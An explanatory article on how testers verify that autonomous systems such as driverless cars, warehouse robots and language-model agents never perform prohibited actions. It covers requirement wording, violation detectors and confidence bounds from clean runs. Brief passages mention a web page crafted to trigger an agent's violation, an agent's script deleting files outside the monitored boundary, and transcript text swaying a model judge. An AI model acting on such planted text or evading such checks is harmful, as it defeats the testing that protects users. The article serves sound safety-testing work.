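# Verifying that an autonomous system does not do what it must not do: scenario tests, stress tests and fault injection

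## Why a prohibition is harder to test than a requirement to perform

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works towards a goal without a person steering it from moment to moment. Driverless cars, delivery robots and pilotless aircraft are physical examples. A software example is a language-model agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a file system. Engineers disagree about where autonomy begins, but *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) emphasises decision-making. People tell the system what to achieve, and the system works out how. By that standard, a robot on an assembly line is automated rather than autonomous, however long it runs without help, because its makers control its surroundings so tightly that they can predict everything it will do.

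According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a person may approve each decision an autonomous system makes, watch and step in only when something goes wrong, or have no role, and one system can switch between these arrangements within a single task.

A positive requirement states what an autonomous system must achieve, usually with a pass mark. A prohibition names an action or outcome, called the prohibited behaviour, that the system must not produce under stated conditions. Verification checks whether the system meets the requirement as written, and validation checks whether the requirement is the right one. Suppose a car must never drive on after hitting someone. A car that stops on the spot after every collision passes verification, even if it stops on a railway crossing. The fault in that case is in the requirement,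 and only validation will reveal it.

Testers do most of this checking by exposing the system to scenarios. A scenario is a described course of events, including its setting and other actors. In one scenario, for example, a child steps out between two parked cars on a wet street at dusk. A run is one execution of the system in one concrete scenario, and a clean run is a run in which the testers detect no violation. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. Car engineers call it the "operational design domain", and their definition, which Leahy and colleagues adopt, includes weather, geography, time of day and road features. The usage distribution describes how often each condition occurs in real use. A dry motorway in daylight makes up a large share of it and a flooded underpass at night a tiny one, although both may lie inside the operating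 domain.

### Two requirements for the same car

Suppose the makers of a driverless car must show that it recognises at least 95% of pedestrians and that it never drives on after hitting one.

Sampling is enough to test whether the car recognises pedestrians. The testers collect 2,000 encounters with pedestrians that resemble real use, and the car recognises 1,940 of them, or 97%. The true rate is then between roughly 96% and 98%, with 95% confidence. This is a threshold test, which the car passes because its measured performance reaches a set mark. It passes despite 60 misses and would still have passed with 61. A single encounter has little effect on the estimate, and more encounters make the estimate more precise.

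If the car hits a pedestrian and drives on in a single run, the claim that it never does so is false, and no number of later clean runs can make it true. Clean runs are much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because each one rules out only one possible counterexample. A few thousand can rule out a violation rate of one in a hundred, but testers learn almost nothing from them about a rate of one in a million.

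The ban also applies only once the car has hit somebody. A fleet could drive for a year without a collision and produce no evidence about what its cars do after one. Distance driven is the natural measure of effort for the recognition test, but it is nearly useless here unless the testers stage the collision, with dummies on a track or in a simulator.

A system can also obey every prohibition by doing nothing. A parked car, for example, never drives on after a collision. The Department of Defense illustrates the tension with two requirements that engineers might write for one robot arm: it shall not contact objects, and it shall grasp the tool. Taken literally, they contradict each other. The absence of violations therefore means little unless the system also does its job in the same test runs.

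Software testers have long checked prohibitions, a practice they call negative testing. *Negative Testing*, a glossary entry from the software testing community Ministry of Testing, gives the examples of a basic account that cannot see the administrator's panel and a read-only field that nobody can edit. Such tests can be quite convincing because the relevant conditions are few and the tester can name them. For a prohibition on a car or a robot, the list of relevant conditions is seldom so short.

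### The presence of bugs and their absence

The best-known statement of the difficulty is by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from an argument about a piece of hardware.

His university had bought a computer with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. One could in principle check it by trying every pair, but there are 2^54 pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each the check would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will therefore perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life. Its users still require every possible multiplication to be correct, because they do not know in advance which ones they will need. Testing a sample is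 not enough, because whole classes of critical multiplications may share a flaw and never appear in the sample.

The remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs is a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay about the remark, gives an exception. If the set of inputs is finite and small enough, trying all of them proves the absence of bugs for that set. For example, a tester can try a function on every date within 10,000 years of today and report that it works for all of them.

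Alan Perlis, an American computer scientist, objected at a 1969 NATO conference, in an exchange reproduced in the mailing-list post *CbyC and unit testing*. He argued that a number of properly studied test cases would be enough, and that the real difficulty was isolating the right ones. Dijkstra answered with a shorter version of his remark. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a few cases can stand for all the others only if the tester knows that the program treats the others in the same way, and the tester can learn this only by looking at how the program works. Dijkstra drew much the same conclusion about the multiplier, arguing that nobody can demonstrate its correctness while treating it as a black box, so the engineer must take its structure into account.

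### What "it never does this" can mean

Much depends on what the person who says "never" is claiming. The sentence can carry any of these meanings:

- The rate claim: in ordinary use, violations occur less often than a stated bound. In symbols, P(violation) < b when conditions arise as the usage distribution describes.
- The list claim: no violation occurs under any condition on a list that the testers have written down.
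- The universal claim: no condition anywhere in the operating domain produces a violation.

Leahy and colleagues give an example of a rate claim: fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. They add that confirming such a figure directly from real driving would put an unverified system on the road for a long time. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous driving for one car.

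A car can meet a limit on its rate of violations and still have a fatal flaw. For example, low sun at a particular junction might always cause the car to drive on after a collision. If this combination occurs once in ten million trips, the car still meets a limit of one violation per million trips. That may be acceptable if the combination arises only by chance, but not if somebody can choose the conditions, because the usage distribution that the testers assumed then no longer applies. An enemy force can create the conditions that trigger a violation every day, and so can the author of a web page that an agent is about to read.

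The list claim avoids that problem because it covers only the conditions on its list, but testing it takes more work than its wording suggests. Dijkstra's multiplier, if it is working, returns the same product for the same pair of numbers every time. A car on a test track can behave differently each time a test is repeated, because of sensor noise and small differences in timing, and a language model may choose its words partly at random. Each condition on the list therefore has its own violation rate, and one run without a violation is not enough to test it.

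Only the universal claim matches the literal sense of "never". Testing can refute that claim, but can establish it only if the operating domain is small enough to test in full. Engineers can sometimes use logic instead to prove that a system satisfies a requirement, but for many complex systems, as Leahy and colleagues explain, they have to prove this for a simplified model. The result then holds for the real system only so far as the model resembles it.

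Each of the main test methods supports some of these claims better than others. In scenario testing, testers run the system through a prepared set of situations and look for violations. The results bear directly on the list claim. They also bear on the rate claim if the testers draw scenarios in the same proportions as the usage distribution. A hand-picked set of difficult cases will not match those proportions.

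Stress testing means choosing or searching for the conditions most likely to produce a violation. A single violation refutes the claim that the system never violates the prohibition. If the search finds none, how much that supports the claim depends on how good the search was. A raw count of violations from a stress test is almost useless for estimating the rate in ordinary use, because the testers sought out conditions likely to cause them. The closest method in the Department of Defense guidebook is automated outlier search and boundary testing, in which software searches a simulated test space for regions where the system's behaviour changes rapidly.

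Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a component, signal, message or tool and watching how the system responds. It adds conditions such as broken sensors and lost messages to the test, so it supports a list claim about those faults and can refute a universal claim that includes them. For a rate claim, testers also need to know how often such faults occur in service, which the experiment cannot measure. The guidebook's nearest equivalent is failure path testing, whose examples include invalid inputs, network failures and exhausted memory.

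A developer who reports ten million kilometres without a violation has supported a claim about how often the car commits violations. That claim can still be right if a critic finds one junction where the car commits one, but the critic has refuted the claim that it never does.

### Why autonomy makes the problem larger

A human driver compensates for many of a car's weaknesses. If the brakes grow soft in the rain, the driver notices and slows down, so brake testers can leave much of the judgement to the driver. The Department of Defense attributes much of the difficulty of covering enough conditions when testing autonomous systems to the absence of a human operator. An autonomous system has to observe the situation and adjust its own behaviour to stay safe, as the operator of a traditional system would, and testers have to find out how well it does both across all the conditions it may meet.

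An autonomous system with a person in reserve still has to be tested differently from one that a person always operates. The guidebook describes a vehicle that drives itself on clear roads but pulls over at roadworks and signals to a remote operator to steer it through. Testers must examine the vehicle on its own, under remote control and during the handover between the two, as well as what it does when it needs a person and nobody responds.

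The next difficulty is the number of conditions. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. The guidebook lists ten weather factors, such as precipitation, sun angle and visibility. It also lists eight terrain factors and seven types of background clutter, including pedestrians, wildlife and other vehicles. If each of these 25 factors takes only three values, there are 3^25 combinations, or about 850 billion. Trying each one once, at one simulated run per second, would take almost 27,000 years, longer than testing Dijkstra's multiplier exhaustively. This count leaves out the actions of adversaries, the behaviour of teammates, and the distances and timing of events.

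Such totals are somewhat suspect because many of the combinations are impossible, and many more make no difference to the prohibition. Air pressure, for example, probably has no effect on whether a car stays put after a collision. Testers could shrink the space enormously if they knew which factors mattered, but they often do not know, and the list contains only the factors that somebody thought of. Leahy and colleagues count the factors nobody thought of, or "unknown unknowns", among the main obstacles to verification, since nobody can model a feature of the environment without knowing that it is there.

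Learned components make it harder to tell which conditions matter. An engineer who has measured a brake at 50 and at 100 kilometres per hour can calculate how it will perform at 75, because the same physics applies at all three speeds. A component trained on data to recognise objects may have no underlying physics model that consistently predicts its outputs, according to the Department of Defense. Good results at noon and at dusk make a good result in mid-afternoon likely but do not guarantee it, and a prohibition must hold in the exceptional cases too. In the guidebook's example, a vision component has learned to react to a certain shade of red instead of to stop signs. It would pass every test that used ordinary signs. The vehicle might then brake for anything of that colour, and testers would discover this only if another red object appeared in one of their scenarios.

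This also limits Dijkstra's recommended solution, which was for engineers to look inside the mechanism. They can read all of a learned component's code and still not find the patterns its outputs depend on, because those patterns come from the training data as well as the design.

Engineers can surround the learned component with a simple monitor that follows fixed rules and can override it, an arrangement the Department of Defense calls runtime assurance. If they keep the monitor small, they can still examine its structure much as Dijkstra proposed for the multiplier. But the monitor can act only on what its sensors register. A rule that keeps the car still after a collision doesn't help if nothing on board has detected that the car hit someone.

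## Stating the prohibition and detecting a violation

Before testers can count violations, somebody must define what a violation is, and the test set-up must be able to recognise one. The same applies to an onboard monitor. "The car shall not endanger pedestrians" is too vague to test, because two people watching the same run may disagree about whether the car broke the rule. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a paper on how to judge test methods for driverless cars, requires any valid test to have objective criteria that leave no room for arbitrary interpretation, and to give reproducible results.

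### Whether a requirement should say "not"

Some engineering guidance advises against writing prohibitions at all. One of the 42 rules in the *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), is to avoid the word "not". INCOSE's reason is that "not" implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in a finite time. In a related rule, INCOSE rejects "always" and "never" because verifying them would take an infinite number of tests.

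INCOSE shows how to rewrite such requirements. "The system shall not fail" becomes a requirement for at least 95% availability, or for a stated average number of operating hours between failures. "The system shall not contain mercury" would need an infinitely precise measurement, so it becomes a limit of 0.025 milligrams per cubic metre on people's exposure to mercury over eight hours. "Shall not be red" is an acceptable exception to the rule once somebody has defined which shades count as red, because testers can then verify the "not" unambiguously.

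Positive wording by itself does little to make a prohibition testable. "The robot shall not come within 2 m of a person" and "the robot shall stay at least 2 m from every person" rule out the same runs, and nobody can confirm that either will always hold. INCOSE's versions are testable because they add a number.

Restating a prohibition as a positive requirement helps when only one response is right. "The car shall not drive on after hitting someone" can become "after a collision, the car shall stop within three seconds and stay there until a person releases it", which testers can check by staging a collision. But "the car shall not hit people" has no such equivalent. Braking, steering away and waiting are each right in some situations, and a requirement to do any one of them would be wrong in the others. A prohibition leaves that choice to the system, which is made autonomous so that it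 can make such choices.

Averages are also a poor substitute for some prohibitions. *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (Philip Koopman, 2024) lists requirements beyond an acceptable total risk, including avoiding negligent driving and an unfair distribution of risk. In another set of slides, Koopman (2024) questions whether safety means minimising the sum of all risks. It is unclear how to calculate the product of a near-zero probability and a catastrophic consequence, or what consequence a design team should assign to blocking a fire engine. He defines a safety constraint as a limit that stakeholders impose on risk or other aspects of the system.

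Testers can apply the prohibition to each run and set a limit on the failure rate across all runs. For example, a robot fails any run in which it comes within 2 m of a person, and the testers try to show that it fails fewer than one run in 10,000, which a finite number of runs can support.

### The arm that must touch nothing and grasp a tool

The Department of Defense uses its example of a robot arm with two conflicting requirements to show how specifying autonomous behaviour can go wrong. Engineers who lack expertise in autonomy may specify the behaviour in so much detail that they introduce such conflicts and leave the autonomy designer nothing to do. Or they may delete the behaviour as "untestable", which leaves the designer with too little information.

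A rule that forbids contact only with the objects on a list allows the arm to hit anything else, including a visitor's hand if the list omits it. No list can include everything that might enter the workspace.

Listing the permitted contacts is safer than listing the forbidden objects. The arm may touch nothing, except that its gripper may touch the tool named in the current task and the tool may touch its tray. Any object that nobody thought of is then forbidden by default. Testers will get some false alarms, for instance when the arm brushes against a hanging cable, but they will see these and can amend the list. With a list of forbidden objects, they might never notice that an object was missing.

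The Department of Defense attributes such problems partly to behaviour that is desirable in some circumstances and undesirable in others. Instructions written for people leave out many of those circumstances because people can usually infer them. The guidebook advises engineers to document the operating constraints they have assumed, check the requirements for conflicts and define which decisions the autonomous system will make.

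### The parts of a testable prohibition

Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 2 m from people while it is moving. Before testers can use this rule, whoever writes it has to settle the following points.

| Part | Question | Possible answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whose behaviour counts? | The robot and anything it carries |
| Act or outcome | What must not happen? | The gap to any person falls below 2 m |
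| Conditions | When does the rule apply? | Whenever the robot's speed exceeds 0.05 m/s |
| Exceptions | When is the act allowed? | A technician has switched on maintenance mode |
| Duration | How long must the act last to count? | A single instant is enough |
| Severity | Which violations are worse? | Contact is worst, then a gap below 1 m, then 1 to 2 m |
| Tolerated rate | What must the tests rule out? | A violation in one run in 10,000 or more |
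| System boundary | Which people and tools belong to the system? | Remote operators and the fleet software |

Vague exceptions are the most damaging flaw in a prohibition. INCOSE's summary sheet, *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), warns against escape clauses such as "where possible" and "if necessary". In a presentation on vehicle testing, Paul Spence quotes a rule against causing accidents with injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Two experts could apply this rule to the same crash and reach opposite verdicts, although it may be a sensible legal standard. Testers need a more precise version, such as a list of situations that a car must be able to handle.

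Severity matters because a plain count does not distinguish minor violations from serious ones. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of a robot that hits someone standing still. The collision might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones.

When writing a prohibition, people most easily forget to define the system boundary. Hawkins and colleagues advise stating safety requirements as behaviour visible from outside the system. A rule about keeping a safe distance from the car in front should therefore apply to the whole vehicle rather than to its brakes. But it is not always obvious where an autonomous system ends. If a remote operator takes over the warehouse robot and steers it into somebody, the makers can call this an operator error and report no violation by the robot.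 Similarly, if a language-model agent writes a script that deletes a customer's files an hour later, the deletion falls outside a boundary drawn around the model alone.

A wide boundary is usually better for counting violations, because the victim suffers the same harm whichever part caused it. Testers can still record whether the software, a tool or a person caused the violation, since the makers need to know this to fix the problem.

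### Where the list of prohibitions comes from

Some prohibitions are obvious, such as the rule against running into people, but engineers find less obvious ones through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.3 Defining safety requirements*, understanding how hazards arise can supply most of a robot's high-level safety requirements.

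One method, which the Department of Defense recommends for autonomous systems, is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a moving robot close to a person. They then draw a diagram of the commands that pass between the parts of the system, including its operators, and of the feedback that returns. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

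- does not give it
- gives it in the wrong circumstances
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Finally, they look for reasons why the controller might do any of these things.

For the warehouse robot's brake command, the analysts might find that the robot fails to brake as a person approaches, brakes too late, or releases the brake before the person has left. They might also find that it brakes so sharply that a tall load falls on someone standing 3 m away. The 2 m rule covers the first three cases, but the falling load needs a separate prohibition.

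Hawkins and colleagues concentrate on the system's decisions. At each decision point, the analysts list what is really there, what the system perceives and what it could do next. If an object lies in a robot's path, for example, the robot can continue, slow down, go round the object, or stop and wait. If it has not detected the object and continues, it will collide with it. If it stops, it may block the way for others. A car that brakes for a cyclist who is not there may be hit from behind. The list of prohibitions also has to include some failures to act, because an insulin pump can harm a patient by keeping its rate unchanged while the patient's blood sugar rises.

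The resulting description of a hazardous scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and its decision. For example, a robot is following a planned path, a static object lies in that path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's belief out of the description because a false belief is only a possible cause. The prohibition should leave it out too. A robot that runs into an undetected person has violated the prohibition, even if it recorded the path as empty.

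Hazard analysis can miss anything that analysts leave out of the diagram or the list of decisions. Hawkins and colleagues ask analysts to consider unexpected encounters unrelated to the system's task, and they suggest independent reviews and simulations to find gaps. These will catch some omissions, but no review can show that none remain. Analysts who think only about accidents may also overlook deliberate attacks. Therefore, if testers see harmful behaviour that breaks no existing rule, they should add a rule instead of recording a clean run.

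### "Always not" and the margin

Once a prohibition has all its parts, engineers can write it as a formula and have a program check every recorded run. They often use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment, now or later". With ¬ for "not", the general form of a prohibition is

G ¬violation

or "always not". With an arrow for "if ... then", the warehouse robot's rule becomes

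G (speed > 0.05 → distance ≥ 2).

A single violation makes this formula false, so a finite recording can refute it. The formula "F stopped" means that the robot eventually stops, which no finite recording can refute because the robot might still stop after the recording ends. INCOSE's summary sheet advises against indefinite words such as "eventually", and adding a deadline solves the problem. For example, G (collision → F[0,3] stopped) means that the car stops within three seconds of any collision, which testers can check with a stopwatch.

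A true-or-false verdict does not reveal how close the robot came to breaking the rule. For that, testers can calculate a signed margin. If d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest person at time t, the margin is

margin = min (d(t) − 2), over all times t at which the robot is moving.

If the smallest distance in a run is 2.3 m, the margin is +0.3 m and the robot has obeyed the rule. If it is 1.7 m, the margin is −0.3 m and the robot has violated the rule. Someone who walks up to the robot after it has stopped does not affect the margin, since the rule no longer applies.

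Suppose the robot is travelling at 1 m/s when a person steps out from behind a shelf 3 m ahead and walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to brake. It travels 0.55 m in that time and the person walks 1.28 m, so they are 1.17 m apart when the robot stops. The margin is −0.83 m, although the robot reacted at once and braked as hard as it could.

The violation was avoidable. If the robot had approached the shelf at 0.3 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking force, it would have stopped 2.17 m from the person, a margin of +0.17 m. The makers may want to add an exception for people who appear suddenly, but that would hide the remedy, which is to slow down at blind corners.

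Testers have little or nothing to measure if nobody comes near the robot or the robot never moves. If the rule's conditions are never met during a run, the formula is true by default, and testers should record that the run did not test the rule. They should also treat very small margins with caution. If they measure the distance ten times a second while the robot and a person approach each other at up to 2.6 m/s, the true minimum may be as much as 13 cm below the smallest measurement.

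The margin shows near misses, and search programs can use it to look for worse conditions. But it does not measure danger. A robot that creeps past someone 1.9 m away violates the rule but may be less dangerous than one that speeds past at 2.1 m.

### Checks from the Highway Code

The warehouse rule was easy to formalise because it already specified a distance, which most rules for human drivers do not. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) tried to turn the UK Highway Code's rules on overtaking into assertions, which are logical statements that a program can check against recorded data.

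They took one clause at a time, rephrased it as a question about the car's behaviour, wrote the question as a logical condition and reviewed the result by hand. A single rule could need five to ten assertions. Some must hold throughout a run, while others apply at a particular moment, such as when the car crosses the centre line, or during a period before or after it. The program also has to detect when each check is relevant. A check for smooth braking, for example, produces meaningless failures while the car should be accelerating.

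One clause of the Code tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. The clause gives no minimum distance, so Harper and colleagues had to choose one. They used a car's stopping distance, including the distance travelled during the driver's thinking time, and checked the gap when the overtaking car crossed the centre line.

Another clause requires drivers to make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead". For this, the team had to model the whole manoeuvre and calculate how much room it would take. The room needed depends on how sharply the car pulls out and cuts back in, so they calculated it for relaxed, nominal and aggressive styles of overtaking.

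They then simulated three runs in which a car overtook a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another car approached. With 76 m between the moving cars at the start, the car overtook safely. With 58 m, the two cars passed within 1 m of each other, and with 36 m they crashed head-on. The nominal check, which matched the car's actual path, passed the safe run and failed the other two. The relaxed check failed all three, and the aggressive check passed the near miss. The verdict depended on an assumption about the car's planned path, which outside testers may not know. Three runs demonstrate the method but are too few to measure how often its verdicts are wrong.

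Harper and colleagues also analysed a video of a human driver who abandoned an overtake when an oncoming car emerged from behind a dip and a bend. They checked the distances in every frame. About six seconds into the manoeuvre, the checks involving the oncoming car changed from pass to fail. The results then went back to pass for a few frames, in light rain and with the car still small in the picture, before changing to fail again. A program that checked only the start of the manoeuvre, or only those few frames, would have reported no violation.

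Some clauses could not be translated at all. The Code tells drivers to use their mirrors and glance into the blind spot before moving out. Testers can check an autonomous car's compliance with this only if the car reports what it perceived and in what order it made its decisions.

### Choosing a violation detector

The violation detector determines whether a run contained the prohibited behaviour. It may be a simulator, a person, another model or a rule applied to the system's logs. Detecting only software crashes is not enough, because a robot can hit somebody without its software crashing.

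Log rules take little compute and give the same result each time, so testers can apply them to every run. They work well if the log contains the relevant facts. But if a robot's sensors miss a person, a rule that relies on the robot's own log will miss the violation too. A rule that searches a language-model agent's log for the delete command will miss a script that removes the files in some other way.

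A simulator has the exact position of every simulated person, whether or not the robot's sensors detect them. This ground truth makes the simulator the best detector for distances and collisions, though only within the simulation. On a test track, cameras around the area or position trackers on the dummies can provide a similar independent record.

Human reviewers are useful where a rule calls for judgement. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump whose alarms must not unnecessarily distract intensive-care nurses, and no log shows directly whether a distraction was necessary. But reviewers are slow, they disagree, and their attention may drift if they watch hundreds of runs in a row without a violation. Having two people review the same sample separately will show how often they disagree.

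A model judge is a language model that reads the transcript of a run and a description of the prohibition, then decides whether the run contained a violation. It can read far more transcripts than people can, and it may recognise when an agent has revealed a secret in different words. But its verdict may change when testers repeat or rephrase the question, and text inside the transcript may influence it. If the judge and the agent are built on the same model, they may also make the same mistakes. Testers should at least keep the judge's version and instructions constant, and check how often its verdicts on the same run differ.

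### Planted violations and false alarms

Every violation the detector misses counts as a clean run and makes the system look safer than it is. Testers therefore need to know the detector's miss rate. They cannot easily estimate it by rechecking a sample of the runs that the detector passed. If the detector missed a violation in one run in 10,000, a careful review of 500 runs will probably find nothing.

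Testers can estimate how often a detector misses violations by planting known ones. For a warehouse robot, they could replace the normal controller with one that drives too close to people, and mix those runs with ordinary ones. If they plant 200 violations and the detector finds 186, it has missed 14, or 7%. With 95% confidence, its true miss rate for violations of this kind is between roughly 4% and 11%.

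The result applies only to violations that resemble the planted ones. A detector that catches every head-on collision may still miss a gap of 1.95 m, so the testers should include marginal cases and report the miss rate for each type. They should not tell the reviewers which runs contain planted violations. If they use a model judge, they should not tune and measure it on the same planted violations. They also need to plant the violations early enough in the detection chain. Editing a log to show a distance of 1.5 m tests the rule that reads the log, but not whether the sensors would have recorded that distance.

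Testers can usually reduce the miss rate by making the detector more sensitive, for example by flagging any gap below 2.2 m, but this also causes more false alarms. If 100,000 runs include five real violations and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the clean runs, reviewers have about 1,000 false alarms to check. At six minutes each, this takes 100 hours, and only about one alarm in 200 is real. Reviewers who have dismissed the last 150 alarms may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

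For this reason, the planted violations should also go through the human review. If the detector catches 93% of them and the reviewers confirm 95% of those, the whole process catches about 88%.

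## How many clean runs support how strong a claim

Suppose the warehouse robot completes 1,000 runs and the detector finds no violations. A robot that broke the 2 m rule in one of every 2,000 runs on average would have about a 61% chance of producing the same record. Testers therefore report an upper bound, the highest violation rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence.

### The bound after a clean test

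Let p be the probability that a run contains a violation. A run is then clean with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probability of a violation in the others, all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)^n.

This probability shrinks as p grows. At 95% confidence, testers reject every value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The upper bound b is the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

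(1 − b)^n = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%. To plan a test, testers turn the formula round and calculate how many clean runs a claim needs:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b).

| Claim: the violation rate is below | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
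|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many clean runs at the same confidence level. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% for the same limit takes only about 50% more.

95% confidence means that a robot whose true rate is at or above the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a robot that passed is 95% likely to be below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely the robot was to be below the bound before the test.

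Whether a rate is low enough depends on how often people use the system. If they use an agent a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 violations a day. To claim fewer than one a day, its makers need about three million clean runs, as many as its users generate in three days. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply the same reasoning to aircraft. Even at a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one.

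### Failing a good system

A test that allows no violations needs the fewest runs, but it fails many systems that meet the claim. Suppose the robot's true violation rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed 1 in 10,000. It will complete 29,956 runs without a violation only 74% of the time. A robot with half the claimed rate will pass just 22% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 1 in 584,000.

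The remedy is a longer test that allows a violation or two. To allow one, testers need enough runs that a robot at the limit would have only a 5% chance of producing zero or one violation. For small p, this means solving

e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05,

which gives np = 4.74, or about 4.74/p runs. Allowing two violations takes about 6.30/p.

| Violations allowed | Runs needed to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a robot with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
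|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 97% |

Each row's test gives a robot that fails 1 run in 10,000 a 5% chance of passing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call the probability of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the probability of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The extra runs reduce only the producer's risk, so a developer who is confident in the robot has a reason to pay for them.

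Testers should still investigate a violation when the total is within the number the test allows. If the violation involved contact with a person, few makers would want to rely on the statistical result.

### Runs that resemble one another

The formula treats 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, which overstates the evidence if the testers wrote only 20 scenarios and ran each one 50 times with small changes in timing. A robot that copes with a particular blind corner once will probably cope with it again, so the repeat runs add little to the first.

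Survey statisticians have a correction for this kind of clustering. If each scenario contributes m runs and the results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0 means repeats of a scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 means every repeat has the same result. If the testers assume a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so their 1,000 runs count as about 93 independent runs and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 3.2%.

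Repeating the same scenarios adds little evidence. If 20 scenarios are run 500 times each, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to 99 independent ones, and no number of further repeats can raise that total above 100. Writing more scenarios helps much more, since 1,000 runs spread over 200 scenarios are equivalent to about 556 independent runs.

Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a record that contains no violations. They can measure how the robot's closest distance to a person varies within and between scenarios, but violations may cluster differently. The 1,000 runs count as about 290 independent runs if the assumed correlation is 0.05, and as 39 if it is 0.5. Testers should therefore report the bound for several values. The formula is also only a rough guide at very low violation rates, because statisticians designed it to estimate the precision of averages.

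Continuous operation creates the same problem less obviously. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give an invented log of a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The monitor makes six decisions while the distance to an object shrinks from 24.6 m to 20.9 m. Counting these as six independent tests would greatly overstate the evidence, and Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is at best an approximation for such data.

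*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that, surprisingly, when tests may be correlated, seeing some failures can allow confidence in a bound to grow towards certainty. This is probably because scattered failures are evidence that results vary from test to test, whereas a clean record might come from tests that all repeat one another.

### Missed violations and uneventful runs

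If the detector finds only a share d of the violations, a clean record bounds the rate of detectable violations, p × d, instead of p. The bound on p becomes 3/(n × d), as if there had been only n × d runs. The robot's detector and reviewers together caught about 88% of the planted violations, so 29,956 clean runs count as about 26,400. The testers need about 34,000 clean runs to support the original claim.

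The two corrections multiply. The 1,000 runs from 20 scenarios, already reduced to 93, are now equivalent to about 82, and the bound is 3.6% instead of the 0.3% calculated from the raw count.

The 88% is an estimate, so testers should use the low end of its range. The estimate also covers only the kinds of violation they planted. If the detector always misses some other kind, no number of clean runs can put an upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

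Some runs are clean because nothing in them could have gone wrong. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a car that meets a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through. It passes the test whether it drives carefully or recklessly. The warehouse testers have the same problem if a person approaches the robot in only 3,000 of their 30,000 runs. The bound of 1 in 10,000 per run is still valid if people approach equally often in real use. For a warehouse with more people, the relevant bound is the one per encounter, which is weaker, at 1 in 1,000.

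### Conditions that differ from real use

In 2016, members of a system-safety mailing list discussed a calculation that about a million miles without a crash would show a driverless car to be at least as good as a human driver. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, added that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as the human drivers, equally often. A million crash-free miles driven only on dry motorways would therefore not support the claim.

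An untested condition can weaken the bound enormously. Suppose the robot does 1% of its real work in a cold store where nobody tested it. After 30,000 clean runs elsewhere, it might still violate the rule every time it enters the cold store. The worst case for its overall rate is

0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1 = about 1%,

which is a hundred times weaker than the bound the testers thought they had. To recover it, they have to test in the cold store, or keep the robot out.

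Testing in conditions harder than real use gives a safe bound on the failure rate in real use only if a system that copes with a hard case also copes with easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* found that most of the eight open autopilots it examined lacked this consistency. To estimate the failure rate in real use from such tests, testers would have to reweight the results, as methods for estimating rare events do.

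Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can have very different reliability for different users. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is for software, and so no way to convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

### Stopping, extending and trying again

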